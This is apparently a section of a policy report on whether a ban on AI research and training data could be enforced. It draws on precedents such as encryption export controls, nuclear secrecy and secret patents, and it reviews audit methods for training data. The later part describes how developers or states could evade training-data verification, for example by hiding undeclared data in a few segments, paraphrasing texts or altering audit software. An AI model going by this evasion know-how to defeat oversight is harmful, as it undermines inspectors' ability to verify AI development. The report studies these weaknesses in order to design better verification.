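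The best-known target was Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who released a free email encryption program called PGP in 1991. Copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges.

The rules also had a large gap, because they did not apply to paper. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), officials told the law professor Peter Junger that a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code needed no licence, but that an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled software. In 1997 PGP's supporters used this gap to take the source code of a new version out of the country as about 6,000 printed pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and had a working program within months.

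No one could take a leading AI model out of a country on paper, since a terabyte of weights would fill hundreds of millions of pages, but the main ideas behind it would fit in a pamphlet.

The controls worked better on companies that wanted to obey the law. For much of the 1990s, American companies sold foreigners software with 40-bit keys, while Americans could buy 128-bit versions. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough to try them all, and in 1995 a French student found a key this way in eight days on borrowed computers. Ordinary users abroad had weak encryption for years, but anybody who looked for stronger encryption could find it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States.

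In January 2000 the US government dropped most of its restrictions on exporting encryption. Companies could export ordinary commercial products with keys of any length after a review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. The old rules still did some damage later. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak export keys from the 1990s and that attackers could trick the sites into using them.

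### Whether code counts as speech

The idea that the US Constitution protects code comes from two lawsuits over these controls. In one, Daniel Bernstein had developed an encryption method as a doctoral student, and the State Department said he would need a licence to publish the program, a paper about it or even instructions in plain English. The department exempted the paper only after Bernstein sued.

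The Ninth Circuit held that the rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which American courts rarely accept. The judges objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, and that applicants had too little protection against delay or a wrong decision. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place.

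In Junger's case, the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that national security could outweigh this protection, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the relaxed rules. Neither lawsuit left a lasting appeals ruling against the controls. Commercial pressure and foreign competition probably did at least as much as the lawsuits to end the controls.

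A newer ruling is less favourable to programmers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey makes it a crime to send such files to residents who are not licensed manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Anyone challenging a restriction must show that the affected use of the code expresses ideas. The company had not described its files well enough for the court to tell whether its use did.

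The Third Circuit rejected the argument that code must be speech because people can learn from it. A bank robbery can also teach people how to rob a bank, but that does not make it speech. The judges also discussed a 2001 case in which another appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs could be speech between programmers, but upheld a ban on it because the ban was aimed at what the code made a computer do.

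Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) still sees some encouragement for technology companies in the ruling, because it confirms that the First Amendment can cover code. In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The plaintiffs then went to the Supreme Court, which told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. A single justice can request a response, so this does not mean that the court will take the case (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

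Under the Third Circuit's test, model weights would probably get less protection than a research paper, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument and most people download them to run the model. Researchers who publish weights so that others can study how a model works would have a better claim to protection. A paper on a new training method is plainly speech, and code published with it for other researchers to check looks much like Bernstein's.

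The proposed ban on AI research would therefore be hardest to defend in US courts where it restricted publication. Officials who reviewed papers in advance would need clear standards, short deadlines and court supervision, and the encryption rules provided none of these. Putting the ban in a treaty would not avoid the problem, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

### Hacking tools

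The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and sensitive technology to put under export controls. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software" to their control lists, mainly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments.

Intrusion software was difficult to define. The members settled on software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's defences, and that also takes or changes data or makes the computer run outside instructions. They controlled the products used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They exempted the software itself because the owner of an infected laptop might otherwise have needed a licence to travel with it.

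That last category included much of what security researchers do to protect people. A researcher who discovers a flaw often writes a small program to prove it exists and sends it to the software's maker, which may be in another country. The program and the explanation may be what an attacker would need. Any definition based on what the code does can't easily separate defensive research from attack tools, and the same problem arises with AI safety research that also improves a model's abilities.

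The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and abandoned the draft after receiving hundreds of comments, most of them hostile. The technology company HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that autumn because of legal complications. In 2017 the members exempted work on reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

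European countries had applied the control much earlier, but each government issued its own licences. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence, then revoked it in 2016 after leaked emails revealed some of the company's customers. Israel is not a member but follows the group's lists, and its defence ministry approved exports of the Pegasus spyware. Much of the spyware trade therefore continued with official permission. Buyers and sellers keep the trade secret, so it is hard to say whether the control slowed it.

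### Nuclear secrets

Physicists began to restrict nuclear research before governments did. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, who saw that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible, asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and others followed. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit arranged a more successful system. Journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. The papers kept their original submission dates, so the authors did not lose credit.

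One result the Americans withheld was that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured much higher absorption in 1941 and chose scarce heavy water instead. This is the best candidate for a real delay caused by self-censorship, but historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered. Some German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army thought pure graphite would cost too much.

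The silence also revealed that secret work was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies later obtained detailed designs from inside the American project. If well-known AI researchers all stopped publishing on one subject, their competitors could draw a similar conclusion.

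The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen who had never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A 1954 law let the government share some of it with companies so they could build a civilian nuclear industry, according to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

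The most famous test of the born-secret doctrine came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. The government had gained a little over half a year of delay. Because it dropped the case, the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

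An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory suggests that secrecy about designs was never the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb. Starting in 1964, the laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information, but not to obtain the plutonium for it. They produced a credible design in about two and a half years, using roughly three person-years of work.

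Obtaining the uranium or plutonium for a bomb costs far more than designing one. The two factory sites that made these materials for the Manhattan Project took more than 80% of its budget, while the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, took about 4%. The Soviet Union had the American design in 1945 but didn't test its first bomb until August 1949, four years after the Americans, because it first needed uranium and reactors. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, estimated that roughly 100 tons of uranium oxide captured in Germany had saved about a year.

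### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. It needed germs and fermenting tanks, but ordinary drug factories use these too, so they were not hard to get, and an outsider who saw them could not conclude much.

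In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but foreign scientists could not investigate at the site until the 1990s. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, was the first senior insider to reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

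The Biological Weapons Convention caused no visible delay to the Soviet biological weapons programme. It may even have helped the programme relative to that of the United States, because the United States had already given up its own biological weapons and did not restart work on them.

This is a discouraging precedent for relying on whistleblowers. It took 14 years for one of tens of thousands of employees to expose the secret, and a covert AI project might need only a few dozen people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Soviet scientists could not easily leave the country or contact foreigners, and the treaty offered them no confidential way to report violations and no asylum.

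### Limits on stem-cell funding

The effects of milder restrictions are easier to measure. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money to study cell lines that already existed, but not to create or study new ones. The policy did not ban any research, so universities could still use private or state money to work on new lines, provided they kept that work separate from federally funded projects.

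Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how the policy changed American research. They counted the later papers that cited 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy, as a measure of how much work built on each discovery. For comparison, they used 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. Both fields began growing quickly in 1998 after American breakthroughs, but the policy applied only to stem cells.

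Their statistical model also adjusts for the age of each paper and other differences, but the central comparison is roughly this:

relative output = (US growth ÷ foreign growth in stem cells) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth in RNA interference)

If American stem-cell papers doubled while foreign ones quadrupled, and RNA interference papers grew equally fast everywhere, relative American output would be 0.5. That is a shortfall of 50%, even though American scientists would be publishing twice as many stem-cell papers as before.

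The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 but averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a difference from other countries. The restriction was still in force, so researchers had found ways to work under it.

Rich universities recovered fastest. Over the whole period, output fell short by about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% elsewhere. The top universities had almost fully recovered after 2003. In 2004, for example, Harvard founded a stem-cell institute, which had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers written jointly with foreign scientists fell behind only in 2001. State funding arrived too late to explain the start of the recovery.

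Output was already 51% short in 2001, although the policy came only in August and a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged researchers. The new administration had also put funding decisions on hold. An AI research ban with unclear boundaries could likewise discourage permitted research before anyone enforced it.

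The results depend partly on which field is used for comparison. When Furman and colleagues compared human embryonic stem-cell research with other kinds of stem-cell research instead of RNA interference, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because scientists could easily move from human embryonic cells to adult or animal ones. Citations are also an imperfect measure of research, and would miss any work that took a completely new direction.

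### Secret patents in the Second World War

The US government restricted knowledge much more directly in the Second World War. From July 1940 the Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret, and could withhold their patents for as long as it thought necessary. Inventors could not appeal, and those who violated an order lost their patent rights. From 1941 they also risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

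The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 applications. They concerned radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and other fields. Nearly all ended on 30 November 1945, though the government kept nuclear inventions secret for longer.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. An invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared the secret inventions from each year with other patents from the same year and technical field. To check that secrecy itself was responsible for the differences, Gross also used 13,131 patents that officials had considered making secret but did not.

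Secrecy orders delayed patents on applications from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average, doubling the usual wait. The effect on later inventions depended on who owned the patent. Among companies without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the comparison patents. Contractors' patents showed no such difference, possibly because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

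The loss of follow-on invention, which Gross calls a "lost generation," was mostly temporary. Patents with short periods of secrecy were more likely than those kept secret longer to be cited by inventions three or four years later, but the gap then faded.

Companies that had received many secrecy orders in a technical field were less likely to patent in it afterwards, until at least 1960. The effect was strongest for small companies and for those without government contracts. Companies may have stopped inventing in these fields or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks the first is more likely, because large companies would have found it easier to rely on trade secrets.

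Gross tested whether the secrets stayed secret by looking at 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Words from secret patents were no more common than others in books or other patents before 1945, but suddenly became more common once the orders ended. The chemical company Du Pont's catalogues show a similar pattern. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they appeared about as often as terms from other patents.

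This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions from the public, but weaker evidence that they kept them from enemies, because a spy who stole a design would not have published it in a book. Most companies also had a patriotic reason to obey, which they might not have under a peacetime ban they thought mistaken.

### What carries over to AI

The cases differ in what people needed in order to get round a restriction and in where it applied.

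| Restriction | Main obstacle for someone evading it | Where it applied | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Getting a copy of the code | United States | Months for PGP, years for ordinary products |
| Hacking tools | Getting a licence or a skilled team | About 40 countries | Unknown |
| Nuclear secrecy | Uranium and plutonium | Mainly the United States | Half a year for the magazine article; years for a bomb, mostly because of materials |
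| Biological weapons | Staying hidden | Most major powers | None visible in the Soviet Union |
| Stem-cell funding | Finding other money | United States | Large for about three years, gone after six |
| Secret patents | Learning of the invention | United States | About two and a half years for early patents |

Knowing how to carry out a large AI training run is of limited use without thousands of chips, much as knowing how to build a nuclear weapon is of limited use without plutonium. Small experiments are more like encryption software, since they need only information and a few machines that are easy to buy. A restriction on AI research would therefore probably work best where it could rely on chip controls. Unlike plutonium, however, the same chips become more powerful when somebody publishes a better method.

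The nuclear industry is also easier to inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher cites this as a precedent for auditors at AI companies. This approach could work for a large company with known offices and data centres, but it would not help with a laboratory whose location is unknown.

The stem-cell figures are the best measurement of how a whole research field reacts, but they come from a much weaker restriction than the proposed ban. Scientists could legally continue with funding from other sources or work with colleagues abroad, and an international ban would prohibit both. A funding limit alone would have very little effect on leading AI companies, which depend on private investors. But a criminal ban would probably reduce open research by more than the 59% seen after the stem-cell restriction,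 which did not require anyone to stop work.

None of these cases is a direct precedent for Scher's guess that such a ban would leave 1–10% of today's effort. The guess may be reasonable for companies and universities that obey the law, but the Soviet programme, where effort increased, is the better guide to what governments would do.

The wartime patents also suggest that secrecy harms people inside a protected group less than those outside it. A government that let its approved laboratories share discoveries privately might keep most of its pace while slowing everyone else. That would suit a country trying to protect a lead, but an agreement meant to slow all AI development would have to restrict the approved laboratories too.

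Most of these restrictions took time to get around. American universities needed about three years to raise private money and build separate stem-cell laboratories. An AI researcher who has a few chips can already run small experiments, so the equivalent delay for that work could be much shorter.

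## Whether the collection of training data can be prevented

Developers have been copying text from the web for years, and anyone can download large archives of it, so a ban on collecting such data would mostly come too late. Governments could still restrict newer material, such as records of conversations with chatbots or tasks commissioned from experts. Much of this material belongs to AI companies.

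### Where training data comes from

Most pre-training data comes from web crawlers, programs that visit a page, save its text and follow its links to other pages. The non-profit Common Crawl has run one since 2008 and gives away its archive. Filtered versions of that archive supplied more than 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). One filtered version, FineWeb, has about 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. A hidden project could therefore get enough text for a large model without running a crawler.

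Pirated collections are just as hard to recall. Books3, a set of about 196,000 pirated books, appeared online in 2020. A Danish anti-piracy group got the website hosting it to take it down in August 2023, but Meta and Anthropic already had copies. Owners of licensed collections have more control, because they can turn away new customers. They can also require customers to delete the data when a contract ends, but can't easily check that they have done so.

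For post-training, companies use records of how people interact with their chatbots and coding assistants. They also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult tasks, and they buy or build practice environments for reinforcement learning. In a typical environment, a model tries to repair a broken program, and automatic tests score the result. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments within a year.

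Few people outside the leading companies have the best environments, so Scher suggests protecting both them and secret methods from theft. Scher expects this to delay hidden projects at first, but not to give lasting assurance that they have made no progress. One reason is that researchers can make environments from public code. In 2025, SWE-smith automatically created 50,000 programming tasks from 128 public code collections.

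Synthetic data is the hardest kind to withhold, because anyone with a good open-weight model can produce it. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers generated about 14,800 tokens a second. At that rate, the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement leaves unmonitored could generate about 2.5 billion tokens a day. A small cluster would be less efficient than DeepSeek's, but even a tenth of that output would be plenty for post-training.

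| Source | Who has it | What a restriction could still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Existing web archives | Anyone who downloads them | Almost nothing |
| New web pages | Websites, until a crawler copies them | Some collection by law-abiding developers |
| Pirated books | Anyone willing to break the law | Use by companies that authors can sue |
| Licensed collections | The owner and each customer | New sales |
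| User records | AI companies and online platforms | Sharing, and use in training |
| Expert-written tasks and practice environments | Their makers and a few AI companies | Publication, sale and some new production |
| Synthetic data | Anyone with a capable model | Use in monitored training runs |

### Websites that refuse crawlers

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in robots.txt, a public text file. OpenAI collects training data with a crawler called GPTBot, and Common Crawl's crawler is called CCBot. The file is only a request, and a crawler that ignores it can still read the pages.

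The number of websites refusing crawlers rose quickly after OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens came from sites that completely refused at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%, and among the largest sources it was 20–33%. Terms of service that restricted crawling or AI use covered 45% of the tokens in one dataset, but most crawlers ignore such terms.

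Later surveys found big differences between kinds of website. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited sites and 25.2% of the top thousand refused GPTBot. The figure was 34% among news outlets, 55% among news outlets rated highly for factual reporting, and only 4% among shopping sites. Start-ups have even less reason to refuse crawlers, since they want people to find them. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, checked 569 start-ups' websites in October 2026 and found that 18 (3.2%) refused at least one training crawler.

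The most recent count of popular sites, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), found that 16.8% of sites with a readable robots.txt file refused GPTBot in November 2026 and 17.8% refused CCBot. AnswerIndex first published a figure of 25.2% for GPTBot because it had counted 715 sites that blocked access to the file as refusing the crawler. Some of those sites may block crawlers with a firewall, which a survey of robots.txt files cannot measure.

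Many publishers want payment more than they want to keep their articles out of AI models. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, a 2025 paper, reports that about 75% of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several large newspapers, including the Washington Post, Le Monde and the Wall Street Journal, admitted OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals and blocked other crawlers. The Wall Street Journal has since started disallowing bots by default, as other publishers have (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*).

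### Whether crawlers obey

Measurements of whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt seem to conflict. Two academic studies from 2025, cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed it. But TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13% of requests from AI bots violated it in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier share. Digiday reports that the share was 30% by the last quarter. TollBit sells websites a system for charging bots, so it benefits from high figures.

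Much of the disagreement probably comes from counting different bots. AI companies use some crawlers to gather training data and others to fetch a page when a user asks about it. OpenAI, Perplexity and Google say robots.txt may not apply to the second kind, because a person requested the page, while Anthropic says its bots obey the file in both cases (PPC Land has reported on these policies). A company could keep its promise about training crawlers and still fetch a page whose owner had blocked those crawlers. If it later trained on its users' conversations without filtering them, text from that page could end up in the model.

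Websites can block bots as well as ask them to stay out. Bay City News, a Californian newsroom, found that bots were ignoring its robots.txt and blocked them by other means (Nakashima 2026, *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*). According to TollBit, the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots more than quadrupled in the year to mid-2025. These measures are less reliable against bots that pose as human visitors.

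European law gives some refusals legal force. Under a 2019 copyright directive, developers may copy material they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, and owners can do so in machine-readable form. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data. Elsewhere compliance is mostly voluntary. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a standard signal for opting out of AI training, but each company set its own timetable and nobody can force them to honour the signal, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

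Even if every crawler obeyed websites' refusals, developers could still train on copies collected earlier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, refused to let Common Crawl visit those same pages.

### Bans with fines behind them

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media to build a face search engine, which it sells mainly to police forces. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The authorities also ordered Clearview to stop collecting photographs of their countries' residents, and several ordered it to delete the ones it had. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 because it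 had not complied.

The fines had little visible effect. Clearview has no European office and argues that European privacy law doesn't apply to it. Its collection grew from about 3 billion images in 2020 to more than 50 billion by 2025. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint, arguing that Clearview had ignored the EU authorities' decisions and that the authorities had found no way to enforce them. The Dutch authority had already said it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible.

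American courts had more leverage because Clearview does business in the United States. To settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data, the company agreed in 2022 to stop selling most private businesses nationwide access to its database. A later settlement gave the people in the database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million, but Clearview kept the database.

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban is defined narrowly enough to enforce against a company in Europe, but higher fines are no easier to collect from a company with no property there.

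The United States has tried to stop sensitive data from reaching rival states. A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts transfers to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It applies once a transaction or series of transactions passes a yearly threshold:

- human genomes of more than 100 Americans
- fingerprints, face scans or other biometric data of more than 1,000
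- precise locations of more than 1,000 devices
- health or financial records of more than 10,000

Selling such data to these countries is generally illegal, and deliberate violators risk up to 20 years in prison. The rule also covers models that can leak their training data. In one of its examples, selling access to a chatbot that can reproduce the health records it was trained on counts as selling the records.

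The rule could keep specialised medical or genetic data from a foreign developer. It would do almost nothing about ordinary language models, because it excludes information that is widely available to the public, such as the FineWeb dataset, which an American can still send to Beijing.

### What the Anthropic settlement cost

Copyright law can make AI developers pay for data without necessarily stopping them from using it. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and three authors sued it in 2024 (*Bartz v. Anthropic*). In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

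The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. If a book has around 100,000 tokens, it covered about 48 billion tokens, or about half a per cent of a 10-trillion-token dataset. At the same price per token, the whole dataset would cost about $300 billion. No developer could pay that, so unlimited liability for all training data would work much like a ban.

But the judge also approved a much cheaper way to get the same books. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. According to the ruling, this cost "many millions of dollars" in total, which works out to far less than $3,000 per book. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to destroy any models or stop training on books it had bought. Days before announcing the settlement, Anthropic had raised $13 billion from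 investors, almost nine times what it agreed to pay.

Liability therefore made piracy expensive for a rich company and would probably ruin a small one. This gives companies a reason to buy or license data instead. It has no effect on a secret state programme, because authors cannot sue one. Other American courts may reject the judge's view of fair use. Two days after the ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal.

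Copyright cases also discourage developers from publishing lists of their training data, because doing so makes them easier to sue. The evidence in *Bartz* came entirely from documents and the company's own admissions, as Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. An agreement that relied on developers to declare their data would need to protect them from lawsuits over what they declared, or they would have a strong reason to leave data out.

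### Orders to delete data and models

Deleting a dataset doesn't remove what a model has learned from it, so regulators sometimes order a company to delete the model too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission gave such an order to Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained face-recognition software on customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models it had built with data collected illegally from children. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face images and the models the company had developed from them.

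These orders can take away the benefit of breaking the rules, at least from a company that obeys them, but they depend largely on the company's word. Everalbum, for instance, had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. None of the three cases involved a leading language model. Deleting one might destroy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of training, so a company would be much more tempted to keep a copy. As with the weights of a dangerous model, inspectors could not prove that every copy was gone.

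### Checking what a model learned from

An agreement could restrict which data developers train on rather than which data they collect. Inspectors would then need to know what data each model was trained on. The best-known method for checking this, from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), needs the developer's cooperation.

1. Before training, the developer runs the whole dataset through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. The code determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character would change both, so the developer cannot later find a more innocent dataset that fits the same model.
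2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints of the unfinished model at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the inspectors receive the data, the training code and the checkpoints.
4. The inspectors test whether each checkpoint could have come from the declared data, and repeat the training between any checkpoints that look suspicious.

The test in the last step uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For any passage,

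memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the passage

A model's memorization of a passage should be highest at the checkpoint straight after it trained on that passage, then fade. If it isn't, the developer probably invented the checkpoint or skipped the passage. Inspectors can test a 1% sample of the data, which adds about 1.3% to the training compute. Repeating parts of the training takes further compute.

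Choi and colleagues tried the method on a small GPT-2 model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, with 18 checkpoints. It caught a developer who joined two different training runs together and one who overstated how much data they had used. Secret additions were harder to detect. In one experiment, the researchers added 5% more data, taken from public code, to a single segment between two checkpoints. The memorisation test missed it completely because inspectors can only test passages they have been given. But the weights had changed more than usual in that segment, and when the researchers repeated the training they got a different result.

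The method can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. Suppose a developer hides some code in the training data for one of 18 segments, and nothing looks unusual. Inspectors who repeat two randomly chosen segments have a one-in-nine chance of finding it. They need a ninth of the original compute and similar hardware.

The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) keeps a much more detailed record. It saves a fingerprint of the weights and the data at every update, and checks about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, by repeating them. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, it caught nearly all secret additions, omissions and substitutions large enough to poison a model. Training took at most 19% longer in the main test. The software would need to work at a far larger scale to check a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

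Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly through the run, which made it easier to find. If inspectors repeat 1% of updates, the chance of catching at least one of m dishonest updates by repetition alone is

1 − 0.99^m

The chance of detection is more than 99% for 500 dishonest updates, but only about 10% for ten. In DeepSeek-V3's largest batches, ten updates covered around 600 million tokens, easily enough for a valuable set of programming problems. The system also relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own computers, which Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't alter. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but a government with skilled hackers might be able to alter the program.

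Reinforcement learning is also a problem for Choi and colleagues' method, which fixes the order of the data in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the data during training. Inspectors would have to check the practice environments and the scoring rules as well as the text.

Developers might also object to handing over their data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. In theory, a developer could reveal even less by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With ZkAudit, which uses such proofs, the developer commits to a dataset and proves that the model was trained on it. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, auditors can then ask questions about the dataset, such as what share of its tokens is code, without seeing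 it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs tied to rules about where the data came from, but only for fine-tuning, a short final round of training on a small dataset.

These proofs are still far too slow for a large run. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one update of DeepSeek-V3 would take most of a day. Other proofs need less computation but prove less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one that certifies how well a finished model performs on questions the auditor chooses. The computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of the run, but it does not identify the training data.

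All these methods start from a training run the developer has declared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes catching undeclared runs by having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The owner would then have to produce a training record that explains each snapshot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers devices on the network cables that log random samples of the data going into the chips, although encryption could make the samples unreadable. Both ideas work only on chips the inspectors know about.

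Without the developer's help, inspectors could only test the finished model. A membership inference test uses how confidently a model predicts a passage to estimate whether the passage was in its training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tried one of the strongest versions on models with up to a billion weights. Given one passage from the training data and one from elsewhere, the test would pick the right one less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for random guessing.

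A dishonest developer could make membership tests even less reliable by paraphrasing the training texts. Ertan and colleagues had AI models do this, then tried nine membership tests on models fine-tuned on the paraphrases. The tests did much worse, although the models had still learned the content. These tests might prompt an investigation, but they are too unreliable to prove a violation.

### How to define a limit on data

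Scher gives an example of a rule for keeping AI systems from doing AI research. Code could make up no more than 5% of a model's training tokens, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research. For comparison, about 17% of the data Meta used to pre-train Llama 3 was code.

Inspectors would first have to decide what counts as code. A Python file obviously does. Less clear cases include a spreadsheet formula, a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, and a web page that explains an algorithm in English. Automatic classifiers could sort most of the data, but developers would have a reason to put useful material into forms that fall just outside the definition.

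A percentage limit also allows a lot of code in a large training run. Five per cent of 10 trillion tokens is 500 billion, five times as many as OpenAI used in 2021 to train Codex, the model behind the first version of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. A developer could raise the allowance by adding worthless text. Post-training uses so little data that a developer could make all of it code and barely change the overall percentage. A workable rule would set an absolute limit as well as a percentage, apply to each stage separately, and count a token every time the model trained on it.

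For synthetic data, Scher mentions three possible limits: on the amount, on which models may produce it, and on the subjects it covers. A limit on the amount would be harder to enforce than it sounds, because people now use AI to edit, translate and draft much of what they publish. Text detectors make mistakes, and paraphrasing can fool them. If the limit included a model's own attempts at problems, it would also prohibit most reinforcement learning. That might be appropriate for a complete halt, but it would restrict much more than people would expect from the term "synthetic data".

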